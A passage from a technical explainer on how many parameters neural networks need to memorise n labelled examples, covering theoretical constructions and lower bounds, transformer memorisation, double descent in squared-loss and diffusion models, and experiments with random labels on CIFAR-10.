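- 2.5w₁ + 1.5w₂ + 0.5w₃ = 0
- 3.5w₁ + 2.5w₂ + 1.5w₃ + 0.5w₄ = 1

Working down the list gives w₁ = 2, w₂ = −6, w₃ = 8 and w₄ = −6. The network has 2 × 4 + 2 = 10 parameters. To fit different labels on the same corners, only the four weights need to change, and a and the kinks can stay the same. In general, n of the 2n + d parameters depend on the labels, and the rest depend only on the positions of the points.

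The count of 2n + d is lower than the usual parameter count for such a network because it includes the shared vector a only once. In an ordinary fully connected layer, each hidden unit has its own d weights, so the total is (d + 2)n, as Yun and colleagues point out. A network can avoid most of these extra weights by computing a·x in a first layer with a single unit, which gives 3n + d + 2 parameters, counting every weight and constant. Zhang and colleagues also show how to trade width for depth. With k layers, each layer needs a width proportional to n/k, and the number of weights stays proportional to n + d.

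### Fewer hidden units with as many parameters

Yun and colleagues reduced the number of hidden units from n to about 4√n for a network with one output. Their network has two hidden layers with H₁ and H₂ ReLU units, and with K outputs it can fit any labels on n distinct points if H₁H₂ is at least about 4nK. With one output, 2√n units in each layer are enough. Each unit must then help fit many points, so they choose the weights so that every point activates its own combination of units.

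The parameter count remains linear in n because every unit in one hidden layer connects to every unit in the next, so two layers of 2√n units have 4n connections between them. Yun and colleagues also prove that the number of units can't be much smaller. A ReLU network with two hidden layers fails to memorise some set of n distinct points if 2H₁H₂ + H₂ + 2 is less than n.

For classification, they avoid multiplying the size of the network by the number of classes, K. They assign each class a different number, fit that number as a single output, and convert it into K outputs with one more hidden layer of 4K units. For ten classes, if the conversion receives only that number, it needs 40 hidden units and 490 parameters, however many images there are. Fitting ten classes therefore doesn't require the 500,000 parameters of the nK rule, and it is reasonable to count each label as one number.

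### What the theorems give for 50,000 images

For CIFAR-10 at its full size, n = 50,000 and d = 3,072. Sontag's bound for smooth networks is 49,999/2, or 25,000 parameters after rounding up. The construction by Zhang and colleagues has 2 × 50,000 + 3,072 = 103,072. The other constructions give the following counts for a network with a single output:

| Construction | Points | Labels | Hidden units | Parameters |
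|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baum | general position | two classes | 17 | 52,259 |
| Zhang and colleagues, shared direction | distinct | any numbers | 50,000 | 103,072 |
| Bubeck and colleagues | general position | any numbers | 68 | 209,033 |
| Yun and colleagues | distinct | any numbers | 896 | 1,578,305 |
| Zhang and colleagues, fully connected | distinct | any numbers | 50,000 | 153,700,000 |

In Yun and colleagues' network, most of the parameters connect the 3,072 input values to the first hidden layer. If a single unit first projected the images onto a line, about 206,000 parameters would be enough to memorise the dataset.

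None of these numbers is an interpolation threshold. The figure of 103,072 comes from an existence proof, and the weights in that proof may be too precise to store. If the projections of 50,000 images were distributed uniformly at random along a line, the smallest gap between neighbours would be around 1/n² of the whole range, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Ordinary 32-bit numbers cannot resolve a gap that small, so some images would become indistinguishable. Even with enough digits, dividing by such small gaps would produce very large weights.

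Training can fail to fit a dataset perfectly even when the network has about four times as many hidden units as would suffice. Yun and colleagues prove that a fully connected ReLU network with one hidden layer can fit any classification of points in general position if it has at least 4n/d + 4K hidden units. That is 126 units for ten classes and the cropped images that Zhang and colleagues used, which have d = 2,352. Zhang and colleagues trained a network of this kind with 512 hidden units on random labels, and it still misclassified 0.66% of the training images.

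Theorems about training need further assumptions. Yun and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent quickly reaches a very low loss if it starts close enough to weights that fit the data, but a random start may be far from any such weights. They cite proofs for random starts, but these assume hidden layers with n⁴ units or more. According to Bubeck and colleagues, Daniely later proved that gradient descent succeeds with a number of units proportional to n/d, at least when the inputs and labels are random.

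Sontag's figure of 25,000 is not a threshold either, because it applies to networks that must be able to fit every arrangement of 50,000 points. CIFAR-10 is only one arrangement, so a smaller network may be able to fit it, even with random labels. Having 25,000 parameters also doesn't guarantee that a network can fit the data.

*Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Siegel, 2023) describes sets of n points that require a number of parameters proportional to n, even with only two labels. The points in these sets can be closer together than e^(−cn), for a positive constant c. With c = 0.001 and n = 50,000, that distance is about 2 × 10⁻²². CIFAR-10 images are much further apart. Their pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so after scaling every image to a length of at most 1, any two different images are still at least about 1/14,000 apart. For points this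 far apart, a deep ReLU network can memorise the labels with fewer parameters than examples.

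## Memorising with fewer parameters than examples

A deep network can memorise the labels of n points with far fewer parameters than Sontag's bound of about n/2 if the points are all at least a minimum distance apart. For large n, about √n parameters are enough, but each weight then needs very many digits, because the weights together must still hold as much information as the labels.

### A minimum distance between points

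In *Provable Memorization via Deep Neural Networks using Sub-linear Parameters*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2020) were the first to prove that a network can memorise n examples with a number of parameters that grows more slowly than n. They call a set of points Δ-separated if the largest distance between any two points is less than Δ times the smallest. For a fixed number of inputs and classes, they prove that about n^(2/3) + log Δ parameters are enough to memorise any labelling of a Δ-separated set of n points.

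Images easily meet this condition. The largest possible distance between two CIFAR-10 images is about 14,000 times the smallest. The theorem uses the logarithm of Δ, so this ratio adds only about 14 to the count.

The network can be as narrow as three units per layer, with about n^(2/3) layers. Park and colleagues also describe shallower networks with more parameters, such as one with about n^(3/4) parameters and √n layers. The depth has to grow with n, because the VC bound requires about n/log n parameters when the number of layers is fixed.

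For n = 50,000, n^(2/3) is about 1,360, but the theorem leaves out large constant factors. Park and colleagues calculate that 0.7 million parameters are enough to memorise one million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, and 4.5 million are enough for 15.8 million labelled objects in 600 classes from the Open Images dataset. Both figures are about 70 times n^(2/3). The same factor would give about 95,000 parameters for CIFAR-10, which is more than one per image, although ten classes should need a smaller factor. The larger dataset needs fewer parameters per example, about 0.3 for Open Images compared with 0.7 for ImageNet.

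### Storing the dataset in a few long numbers

Vardi and colleagues reduced the number of parameters to about √(n log n), plus d for the inputs. Their network is at most 12 units wide, works in three stages, and stores the dataset in the digits of its weights.

The first stage projects the points onto a line, as in the construction by Zhang and colleagues, but uses a direction that keeps any two points from ending up too close. There is always a direction that shrinks no distance by more than a factor of about n²√d. The network then stretches the line until neighbouring points are at least 2 apart, so rounding each position down to a whole number leaves all the positions different.

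The second stage divides the points on the line into about √(n log n) groups of consecutive points. For each group, the network stores two long integers as weights. One is formed by concatenating the rounded positions of the group's points, and the other by concatenating their labels. For any input, the second stage finds the group the input belongs to and passes that group's two integers to the next stage.

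The third stage splits the two integers back into separate positions and labels. It compares each stored position with the input's position and outputs the label of the match.

As an example, take nine points that the first stage has placed at 3.4, 7.1, 12.8, 18.0, 25.3, 31.6, 40.2, 46.9 and 52.5, with labels from 0 to 9. Using decimal digits for readability, three groups of three give:

| Group | Rounded positions | Labels | Position integer | Label integer |
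|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 03, 07, 12 | 4, 0, 7 | 030712 | 407 |
| 2 | 18, 25, 31 | 1, 9, 4 | 182531 | 194 |
| 3 | 40, 46, 52 | 2, 2, 8 | 404652 | 228 |

Suppose the input is the point at 25.3. To find its group, the network uses one small block of units per group. Writing r(t) for max(t, 0), the block for a group that runs from a to b calculates

r(1 − r(2a − 2x)) + r(1 − r(2x − 2b)) − 1.

This equals 1 if x is between a and b, and 0 if x is more than half a unit outside that range. The second group runs from 18 to 32, allowing for rounding, so its block outputs 1 and the other two output 0. The network multiplies each block's output by that group's integers and adds the results, which leaves 182531 and 194.

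The third stage takes the first two digits of 182531, which are 18, and the first digit of 194, which is 1. Since 25.3 is not between 18 and 19, the stage adds nothing to the output. The next digits are 25 and 9. Since 25.3 is between 25 and 26, the stage adds 9. The last position, 31, doesn't match, so the final output is 9, the correct label.

The third stage saves parameters because its weights don't depend on the dataset. It receives the long integers as inputs, so the same decoder works for every group. The toy network needs three blocks to find the group and three decoding steps, instead of a separate part for each of the nine points.

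In general, suppose there are m groups and each position takes b binary digits. Finding the group takes about 3m layers, and decoding takes about 3bn/m. More groups lengthen the search but shorten the decoding, and the total number of layers is smallest when the two are equal, at m = √(nb). If the smallest distance between points shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n, b is proportional to log n and the total is proportional to √(n log n).

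The minimum distance between points matters because closer points need more digits to tell them apart, and each extra digit takes more layers to decode.

### Reading a digit with ReLU units

The decoder has to extract binary digits using only ReLU units, which it does with a function that Vardi and colleagues take from earlier work by Telgarsky:

φ(z) = r(r(2z) − r(4z − 2)).

As z goes from 0 to 1, φ(z) rises from 0 to a peak of 1 at z = 1/2, then falls back to 0. Applying φ twice gives two peaks, three times gives four, and each further application doubles the number. The i-th binary digit of z is 1 where the curve from i applications slopes downwards. To find the direction of the slope, the network also applies φ i times to a slightly larger number and compares the two results.

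For example, here is how it would read the first four binary digits of 0.6, using 0.61 for comparison:

| Applications of φ | Starting from 0.60 | Starting from 0.61 | Slope | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.78 | down | 1 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.44 | up | 0 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.88 | up | 0 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.24 | down | 1 |

In binary, 0.6 does begin 0.1001. Reading more digits requires a comparison number closer to 0.6.

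A deep network needs only a few more layers, with a handful of units, for each digit. A network with one hidden layer would need about 2^i units to produce the same curve as i applications, because each unit adds at most one bend.

### Why the count can't fall much further

The VC bound implies that a deep ReLU network needs at least about √n parameters, and the construction uses at most about √(log n) times that many. Vardi and colleagues prove that this extra factor is necessary if the number of classes grows as a power of n.

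So memorising every well-separated set of n points takes hardly more parameters than shattering a single set chosen to suit the network. This is surprising because the two tasks are very different when there is no minimum distance between points.

The VC bound holds however many bits each weight has. The sin(bx) model can reach any digit of its single weight in one step, but a ReLU network needs extra layers for each digit, and those layers add parameters. Making the weights longer than about √n bits therefore doesn't reduce the number of parameters any further.

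### Trading parameters for depth

The network has about √n layers, far more than most networks in use. Vardi and colleagues also prove a version for networks limited to depth L, for any L from 1 to √n. They divide the dataset into n/L² subsets of L² points and build a narrow network for each subset, with about L layers and L parameters. Each narrow network outputs zero for points outside its subset, so the full network can run them side by side and add their outputs.

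The total is about n/L parameters, and the VC bound for networks of depth L shows that this is optimal up to logarithmic factors. With 50,000 examples and L = 10, there are 500 subsets of 100 points each, and the total is 5,000 parameters, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

### Trading parameters for longer weights

Bit complexity, the number of bits needed to write one weight, sets another limit. If each weight is limited to about B bits, where B is at most √n, Vardi and colleagues divide the data into n/B² subsets of B² points. Each subset again gets its own small network, with about B parameters of B bits each. This time the small networks run one after another, each adding its output to a running total. The whole network has about n/B parameters.

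A simple count shows that no network can do much better. As before, a fixed architecture needs at least one setting of its weights for each labelling. With p weights of B bits each, there are at most 2^(pB) settings, and there are 2ⁿ ways to give n points two labels. Therefore

2^(pB) ≥ 2ⁿ, and so p ≥ n/B.

With K classes there are Kⁿ labellings, and the same argument gives p ≥ n log₂(K)/B. For CIFAR-10, n log₂(K) is 166,096 bits, which gives:

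| Bits per weight | Fewest parameters the count allows |
|---|---|
| 8 | 20,763 |
| 16 | 10,382 |
| 32 | 5,191 |
| 64 | 2,596 |
| 742 | 224 |

The count assumes the connections stay the same for every labelling. Vardi and colleagues also allow the connections to vary, so the choice of connections can store information too. Specifying the two ends of a connection takes up to about 2 log₂ p bits, so the condition becomes p(B + 2 log₂ p) ≥ n log₂ K. With 32-bit weights, the minimum for CIFAR-10 then falls from 5,191 to about 3,000.

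The number of parameters can therefore fall below n log₂(K)/B only if each weight has more bits, ignoring the information that the network's wiring can store. With 32-bit weights, this counting argument doesn't rule out memorising CIFAR-10 with about a tenth as many parameters as images. But at any fixed precision, the minimum number of parameters grows at least nearly in proportion to n. Using only about √n parameters requires the number of bits per weight to grow like √n too.

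### The cost for 50,000 images

A network with only √n weights (about 224) would need at least 742 bits per weight, whereas computers usually store a number in 32 or 64 bits.

The actual construction is much larger, because projecting the images onto a line takes one weight for each of the 3,072 pixel values, which is already about 14 times √n. Vardi and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the input dimension d is at most about √n. A network with fewer than 3,072 parameters would have to ignore some of the pixel values.

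After the projection and stretching, the positions of the images can be as large as

10n²√(πd)/δ,

where δ is the smallest distance between two images after scaling them to a length of at most 1. For CIFAR-10, δ is at least about 1/14,000, so the limit is about 3.5 × 10¹⁶, and each position takes 55 bits. Each label takes only four. Most of the stored digits therefore help the network recognise an image, and few of them record its class.

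For CIFAR-10, the group size used in the proof gives 884 groups of up to 57 images, and the integer holding a group's positions has about 3,100 bits. Following the proof exactly takes about 2,700 layers to find the group and 9,500 to decode it. Each layer needs at least five non-zero weights to pass its results to the next, so the network has more than 60,000 parameters, which is more than one per image.

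The advantage appears only with much larger datasets. For a billion images of the same size, the same formulas give about 2 million layers. Even if every layer had 12 units and all possible connections, for 156 parameters per layer, the total would be about 310 million, less than a third of the number of images.

Vardi and colleagues suggest that the interpolation threshold may also be much smaller than n. Their theorem doesn't establish this, because it constructs the weights directly and doesn't show that training would find them. Yang and Yang, who use similar constructions, leave the same question open and warn that the long weights may be sensitive to numerical errors.

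### How width, depth and distance interact

The network by Yun and colleagues has two hidden layers with about 2√n units each, whereas the one by Vardi and colleagues is 12 units wide and very deep. Both have √n hidden units, up to constant and logarithmic factors. In a March 2026 version of their work, Yang and Yang show that the same holds for the shapes in between.

For points in a ball of radius 1 at least δ apart, and a fixed number of inputs, they construct networks of width W and depth L with

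W²L² log W proportional to n(log(1/δ) + log K).

If δ shrinks like a power of 1/n and K grows no faster than a power of n, this means that WL, the number of hidden units, is about √n up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that WL can't be much smaller. CIFAR-10 fits this case, since ln(1/δ) is about 9.6 and ln n is about 10.8.

The number of parameters is proportional to W²L, because every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. With WL fixed, W²L is W times √n, so narrow networks have the fewest parameters. For n = 50,000, leaving out constants and logarithms:

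| Width | Depth | Hidden units | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56 | 224 | 896 |
| 16 | 14 | 224 | 3,584 |
| 112 | 2 | 224 | 25,088 |

Yang and Yang use extra width by changing the decoder to extract several positions and labels at once. Decoding g of them in parallel takes a width of about 2^g, so saving a moderate number of layers requires a much wider network.

Their lower bound also shows what happens as points get closer together. The number of parameters must be at least proportional to

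log(1/δ) + √(n log K),

until this reaches n, where it stops rising because about n parameters are always enough. When δ shrinks like a power of 1/n, the square root is the larger term, and closer points make little difference. When log(1/δ) is as large as n, the requirement is proportional to n again.

In between, the exact growth of the minimum number of parameters is unknown. Suppose there are two possible labels and δ is e^(−√n), which is about 10⁻⁹⁷ for 50,000 points. The lower bound is then proportional to √n, while the narrow networks by Yang and Yang use a number of parameters proportional to n^(3/4).

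Siegel's *Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks* gives an explicit bound for exponentially close points. If a ReLU network can memorise two labels on every set of n points in the ball at least δ apart, and δ is less than e^(−cn) for a certain constant c, then it has at least n/6 parameters. For 50,000 points, that is 8,334. Sontag's bound for arbitrary points is about three times as high, but it does not specify how close the points have to be.

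The proof starts with T evenly spaced points on a line, where T is much larger than n, and divides them into neighbouring pairs. If a network can memorise any n of these points, then for any choice of n/2 pairs it can give the two points in each pair opposite labels. The number of such choices grows like T^(n/2). A ReLU network of a given size can change sign only a limited number of times along the line, so each sign pattern it produces works for only a limited number of choices, and that limit doesn't depend on T. The number of sign patterns the network must be able to produce therefore also grows like T^(n/2).

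But Warren's theorem on the signs of polynomials implies that p parameters can produce only about T^p patterns. The factors left out of both counts don't depend on T, so they become unimportant once T is exponentially large in n. Comparing the exponents then shows that p must be proportional to n.

Separation helps only when the labels come from a finite list, because the bound of n parameters for arbitrary real labels holds however far apart the points are. Fitting real labels approximately needs far fewer parameters. For labels within a fixed range, Vardi and colleagues divide the range into small intervals and treat each interval as a class, so halving the permitted error adds only one bit per label.

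### Transformers

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its feed-forward layers apply the same small network to each token separately, and its attention layers combine information from different tokens. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024) examines how many parameters a transformer needs to memorise one label for each of n sequences, as in next-token prediction. The paper assumes that different tokens are at least a minimum distance apart, and that the number of values describing each token is at most about √n.

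They prove that about √n parameters are enough, apart from logarithmic factors, and that sequence length has almost no effect on this number. A transformer reuses the same weights for every token, whereas an ordinary network that took the whole sequence as a single input would need weights for every value of every token.

A single attention layer that only takes an average is enough. The first feed-forward part turns each token into a number, attention averages these numbers, and the second feed-forward part finds the label using the construction by Vardi and colleagues. For example, if tokens a, b and c become 1, 10 and 100, the sequences "a a b", "a b b" and "b c c" have averages of 4, 7 and 70. Because averaging ignores order, two sequences with the same tokens in a different order must have the same label if they end in the same token.

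The lower bound of about √n parameters comes from sequences that repeat one token. With only one distinct token to attend to, the transformer behaves like an ordinary feed-forward network, so the VC bound applies. Each weight in the construction again takes about √n bits, for a total of about n bits.

If every token in n sequences of length T needs its own label, there are nT labels to memorise, and Kajitsuka and Sato show that about √(nT) parameters are enough. For 50,000 sequences of 1,000 tokens, √(nT) is about 7,100, compared with √n, or about 224, when each sequence has one label. They prove that this is close to optimal for a simplified form of attention that uses only the highest-scoring tokens. Whether transformers with ordinary attention could memorise the labels with fewer parameters is an open problem.

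Other results for transformers give much larger numbers because they cover harder tasks. *Next-token prediction capacity* (2024) considers models that must output a number for every token in the vocabulary instead of a single label. A one-layer transformer then needs a number of parameters proportional to the number of different contexts times the size of the vocabulary. This is the nK rule again, with contexts as examples and tokens as classes. For 50,000 contexts and a vocabulary of ten, it gives on the order of 500,000 parameters.

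Parameter counts for transformers also depend on whether they include the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that the width needed to memorise random facts grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, but the embedding table in their experiments grew with the dataset.

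The √n result for transformers also depends on weights with many digits. In *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities*, Yu, Gao and Zhang (2025) fix the number of digits in each weight and prove that memorising certain datasets of n examples then takes a number of parameters proportional to n, ignoring smaller factors. This holds even when the transformer uses chain of thought, writing out intermediate steps before its answer. The counting argument still applies because the same weights determine both the steps and the answer, so p weights of B bits give at most 2^(pB) ways of labelling the data.

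## How many examples trained networks actually fit

Vardi and colleagues, whose construction memorises N examples with only about √N parameters, suggest that the interpolation threshold of trained networks "may be much smaller than N". Experiments with random labels have not found a threshold near √N. With K classes, the threshold is close to NK parameters when training uses squared loss and closer to N when it uses cross-entropy. Trained networks sometimes fit more examples than they have parameters, mostly when the labels follow a pattern the network can learn.

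### Squared loss and the rank of the Hessian

The nK rule began as a count of equations, which is only a rule of thumb for neural networks. *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (Singh, Lucchi and colleagues, 2022) gives a better argument for it. The paper studies the Hessian, the p × p matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights, which describes how the loss curves around the trained weights. The rank of the Hessian is the number of independent directions in which the loss curves.

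For squared loss and a nearly exact fit, the Hessian is, up to a constant factor,

H = (1/n) Σ g gᵀ.

The sum has one term for each output on each training example, and g is the gradient of that output with respect to the p weights. (The full formula has a second part, but the training errors multiply it, so it vanishes when the fit is exact.) Each term curves the loss in a single direction. There are nK terms, so the rank is at most nK, and it can't exceed p either. Without redundancy,

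rank of H = min(p, nK).

The rank is at most the smaller of p, the number of parameters, and nK, the number of equations. Near p = nK, the gradients barely span all the available directions, so the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of H, which is the curvature in its least curved direction, comes close to zero. In linear regression with one output, the eigenvalues of H are the squared singular values of the feature matrix, divided by n. The peak in a neural network therefore has the same source as the peak in linear regression.

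Singh and colleagues derive a lower bound on test loss that is inversely proportional to this smallest eigenvalue. For squared loss and a single output, they prove that the bound becomes infinite when p/n reaches a constant, typically about 1. The proof assumes that the gradients behave like independent random vectors at the start of training, and that training changes the smallest eigenvalue by no more than a constant factor. For several outputs, they rely on the rank argument and experiments. They trained two- and three-layer networks on a small, deliberately difficult variant of MNIST. Test loss peaked at about nK parameters, and the smallest non-zero eigenvalue fell almost to zero at the same size. The networks were small because calculating every eigenvalue takes time proportional to p³.

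Redundancy in the data or the parameters moves the threshold away from nK. If 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images were exact copies of others, with the same labels, the largest possible rank would fall from 500,000 to 450,000, and the threshold would fall with it. Redundant parameters raise the threshold, because the network needs more parameters in total to reach the same rank. For example, a weight attached to a pixel that is black in every training image doesn't help fit the training data.

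Each hidden neuron in a ReLU network has one redundant parameter, because doubling its incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. Spigler and colleagues measured the number of parameters that independently affect the output in networks trained on MNIST, and found no other redundancy. In Belkin and colleagues' MNIST network with 50 hidden neurons, 50 of the 39,760 parameters would be redundant for this reason. Badly designed networks can have many more redundant parameters. For example, if a neuron is never active on any training example, none of its weights help fit the data.

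### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate images by starting from pure noise and gradually removing it, also train with squared loss. During training, the program adds random noise to an image and the network learns to predict that noise. The network has one output for each pixel value, so K equals d, and it has far more equations to fit than a classifier does.

Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, paired each of n training images with m fixed draws of noise, making nm training examples. They calculated the exact learning curves of a random-features model, in which only the output weights are trainable. With N features and d outputs, the model has Nd trainable weights and nmd equations to fit. Test loss peaks when N is about nm, as the nK rule predicts if each noisy copy of an image counts as a separate example.

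They then trained U-Nets, the usual networks for this task, on 512 to 8,192 small greyscale photographs of faces. The networks had between 29,000 and 240 million parameters. The peak again moved to larger networks when there were more images or more noise draws per image.

Ordinary training draws new noise each time it uses an image, so m, the number of noisy copies per image, is roughly the number of passes through the data. Urfin and colleagues put this at about 2,000 for a standard diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. The 50,000 images then become 100 million noisy ones with 3,072 outputs each, and the random-features rule puts the peak at about 3 × 10¹¹ weights. This is only a rough guide to where a U-Net would peak, but it explains why diffusion models in practice are far below their interpolation threshold.

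Diffusion models can start copying their training images with far fewer parameters than they need to reach zero training loss. In the random-features model, test loss starts to rise when N is about n, however many noise draws there are. With many noise draws per image, the model with the lowest possible training loss steers every noisy input back towards the training images. Larger networks come closer to this solution and so reproduce their training images instead of generating new ones. After the peak, test loss falls again but levels off above its first minimum. In the experiments, stopping training early removed both the peak and the high plateau, and the largest networks then did best.

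### Cross-entropy

Most classifiers use cross-entropy, for which the rank argument suggests a slightly different threshold of (K − 1)n parameters, or 450,000 for CIFAR-10. Adding the same number to all K scores doesn't change the predicted probabilities, so the loss on each example curves in at most K − 1 directions.

In experiments, the peak occurs at a much smaller size. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work by Greydanus in which test loss with cross-entropy peaked at about n parameters, and they found the same in their own networks with one hidden layer. Test error had only a slight peak there.

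Their explanation is that the curvature itself disappears. If the network gives the correct class probability q, the curvature of the loss with respect to that class's score is q(1 − q). This is 0.25 when q is 0.5, but about 0.001 when q is 0.999. As the network becomes certain of every training label, the whole Hessian shrinks towards zero, and the lower bound on test loss grows without limit. They observed this near p = n after 40,000 passes through the data, but not in much larger networks.

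This account is less complete than the one for squared loss because it explains why test loss is high when the Hessian vanishes, but doesn't predict that the Hessian will vanish near n. Singh and colleagues only hypothesise that stochastic gradient descent ends up at such solutions there. A threshold lower than nK is still reasonable, because a classifier doesn't have to match K target numbers for each example.

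### Random labels and the jamming transition

The relation between the threshold and n is easiest to measure when the data has no pattern to learn. In *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2018) placed random points on a sphere and assigned each point one of two labels at random. They trained a network large enough to fit all the points, then trained narrower and narrower networks until one failed to fit them.

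With cross-entropy, the threshold came closer to being proportional to n as training got longer. When training was short and n was large, no network fitted all the points. After a million steps, the threshold hardly depended on the number of hidden layers or the input dimension. The optimiser and step size had only a mild effect.

A squared hinge loss, which is zero once every point is on the correct side of the boundary by a set margin, gave a more precise measurement of how many points a network can fit per parameter. Networks with about 8,000 parameters and two, three or five hidden layers reached zero loss when there were fewer than 2.8 points per parameter, and failed when there were more than 2.9. In between, the loss was still changing after ten million steps. At this ratio, 50,000 points with two random labels would need between 17,200 and 17,900 parameters.

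That is fewer than the 25,000 parameters in Sontag's lower bound, but it does not contradict the bound, because these networks only had to fit typical labellings of randomly placed points. A better comparison is Cover's capacity for a single threshold unit, which is two random labels per weight. Hidden layers let each parameter fit about 40% more points than that.

Geiger and colleagues also argue that training can't get stuck once a network has enough parameters. Suppose training stops at a minimum where some points still violate the margin. The Hessian then has two parts:

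- The first part comes from the gradients of the violated points. Its rank is at most the number of violated points, so it is flat in all the remaining directions.
- The second part comes from the curvature of the network's own output. It slopes downwards in some fraction C₀ of all directions.

At a true minimum, no direction can be flat in the first part and go downhill in the second, because moving that way would lower the loss. There must therefore be at least C₀p violated points. Since there are only n points in total, a bad minimum requires

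p ≤ n/C₀.

For networks with the smooth activation function tanh, the measured C₀ was about 0.43, so training should always succeed with more than about 2.3n parameters. For ReLU networks, C₀ is about 0.5, but the kinks in the ReLU function can hold the weights in place in 21% to 25% of directions. This weakens the bound to 4n, or 200,000 parameters for 50,000 points. The argument isn't rigorous because it relies on measured values of C₀ and on nearly all the parameters affecting the output. But it explains why training on random labels needs only a fixed number of parameters per example, and the measured thresholds were all below the bound.

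Spigler and colleagues found that the threshold was much lower for real digits than for random data, and that it grew more slowly than n. They reduced each MNIST image to its first ten principal components so that the first layer wouldn't contain most of the weights. They suggest that the threshold might level off, in which case a network of fixed size could fit any number of digits, but they leave the exact relation between the threshold and n open.

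These results can't rule out a threshold near √n for much deeper networks, because the theorems reach √n only by adding layers as n grows. For random labels in networks with up to five hidden layers, theory predicts that the threshold grows nearly linearly with n.

### A five-layer network on CIFAR-10

The five-layer convolutional networks of Nakkiran and colleagues allow a direct test of the nK rule. Their four convolutional layers have k, 2k, 4k and 8k filters, and each filter has 3 × 3 weights for every channel it receives. The parameters are:

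- convolution weights: 9 × (3k + 2k² + 8k² + 32k²) = 378k² + 27k
- one constant per filter: 15k
- a scale and a shift per filter, for normalisation: 30k
- the final layer, with 8k inputs and ten outputs: 80k + 10

These add up to the formula given earlier, 378k² + 152k + 10.

Cheng and Spiegel used the same layer sizes when they trained networks on CIFAR-10 with entirely random labels. Their normalisation was different but also has a scale and a shift per filter, so the formula still applies. They trained each network with cross-entropy loss and no data augmentation for 200,000 steps of 128 images, or 512 passes through the data.

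Training loss approached zero near the peak in test loss. At width 14, the test loss was 3.8 times that of the Bayesian average, and they report a ratio of roughly four at the peak. The peak is therefore at or close to width 14. Their nearest other widths were 10 and 20:

| Width k | Parameters | Parameters per image |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39,330 | 0.8 |
| 14 | 76,226 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 154,250 | 3.1 |
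| 32 | 391,946 | 7.8 |
| 48 | 878,218 | 17.6 |

The gaps between the widths make the threshold uncertain by about a factor of two either way, but it is still far below the nK rule's 500,000 parameters. One parameter per image is a much better estimate for this network, although slightly too low.

The same estimate fails badly for a fully connected network. Zhang and colleagues' network with 512 hidden neurons had 16 times as many parameters as the convolutional network at width 14, but still misclassified a few of the randomly labelled images. The two experiments differ in training details and image size, so the comparison is imprecise, but it shows that a parameter count alone can't predict whether training will fit 50,000 random labels.

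Zhang and colleagues also trained Inception V3, a classifier with about 25 million parameters, on ImageNet with random labels. It correctly classified 95.2% of the more than one million training images. Belkin and colleagues had estimated that an exact fit might take 10⁹ parameters, about 40 times as many. Inception V3 did not fit the last 5%, so this result does not establish how many parameters an exact fit needs. But a network 40 times too small should not have come so close, especially with random labels. Belkin and colleagues' estimate may still be reasonable for squared loss. For networks trained with cross-entropy, it gives little reason to think that typical ImageNet classifiers are far to the left of the peak.

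### Measuring capacity across architectures and optimisers

*Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (2024) is the broadest attempt to measure effective model complexity (EMC), the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit. The researchers trained each network on a small sample. If it classified every example correctly, they started again with new random weights and a larger, newly drawn sample. They repeated this until the network failed, and retried each failure three times with different random starts.

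A network can also fail to fit the data because training ended too early. To rule this out, the researchers required the gradient to be close to zero and the loss to have stopped falling for ten passes through the data. They also checked that the Hessian had no eigenvalue below −0.01, to confirm that the network had reached a minimum and not a saddle point, from which the loss could still fall. Accepting 98% accuracy instead of 100% made little difference to the results.

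Most standard datasets were too small for these measurements, because a large network can fit every image in them. The researchers therefore used another model to generate 20 million images in ten classes. With random labels, both fully connected and convolutional networks fitted significantly fewer images than they had parameters, and the number they fitted grew roughly in proportion to the parameter count. With the original labels, convolutional networks could fit more images than they had parameters, but fully connected networks could not.

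This agrees with the result for the five-layer network, which needed about 1.5 parameters per random label. It seems to conflict with the 2.8 points per parameter that Geiger and colleagues measured, but they used two classes instead of ten, and random points instead of images. *Just How Flexible* reports that both kinds of network fitted more examples when trained on random noise instead of images, probably because random points in many dimensions are far apart and so easier to separate. The type of input may therefore account for part of the difference.

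Convolutional networks fitted more images per parameter than fully connected networks or vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them as a sequence. They also did so with random labels, so the advantage doesn't come only from recognising real objects. Applying one fixed shuffle to the pixels of every image reduced the number that convolutional networks could fit. The shuffle made no difference to fully connected networks, which have no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. In residual networks, adding layers increased capacity more per parameter than adding filters, whereas depth had little effect in the experiments of Geiger and colleagues.

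The researchers also varied the number of classes by merging the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 at random. More classes made the images harder to fit with the original labels but easier to fit with random ones. The random-label result is the opposite of what the nK rule predicts. The amount of information to store doesn't explain it either, since a random label from 100 classes carries 6.6 times as many bits as one from two. The researchers suggest that with few classes, a network has to give the same label to many images that look nothing alike, which works against its tendency to group similar images.

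The effect of the optimiser depended on the labels too. With the original labels, stochastic gradient descent fitted more images than gradient descent on the whole training set at once, and about as many as Shampoo, a more elaborate optimiser that estimates curvature. With random labels, these advantages disappeared. The better optimisers therefore seem to fit more images by finding patterns that the images share, rather than by storing more labels individually. Networks with ReLU fitted more images than networks with tanh, and a penalty on large weights reduced the number fitted.

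The more a network's EMC increased with the original labels compared with random ones, the smaller the difference between its training and test performance tended to be. The correlation between this increase and the difference in performance was −0.93 for convolutional networks and −0.87 for fully connected ones.

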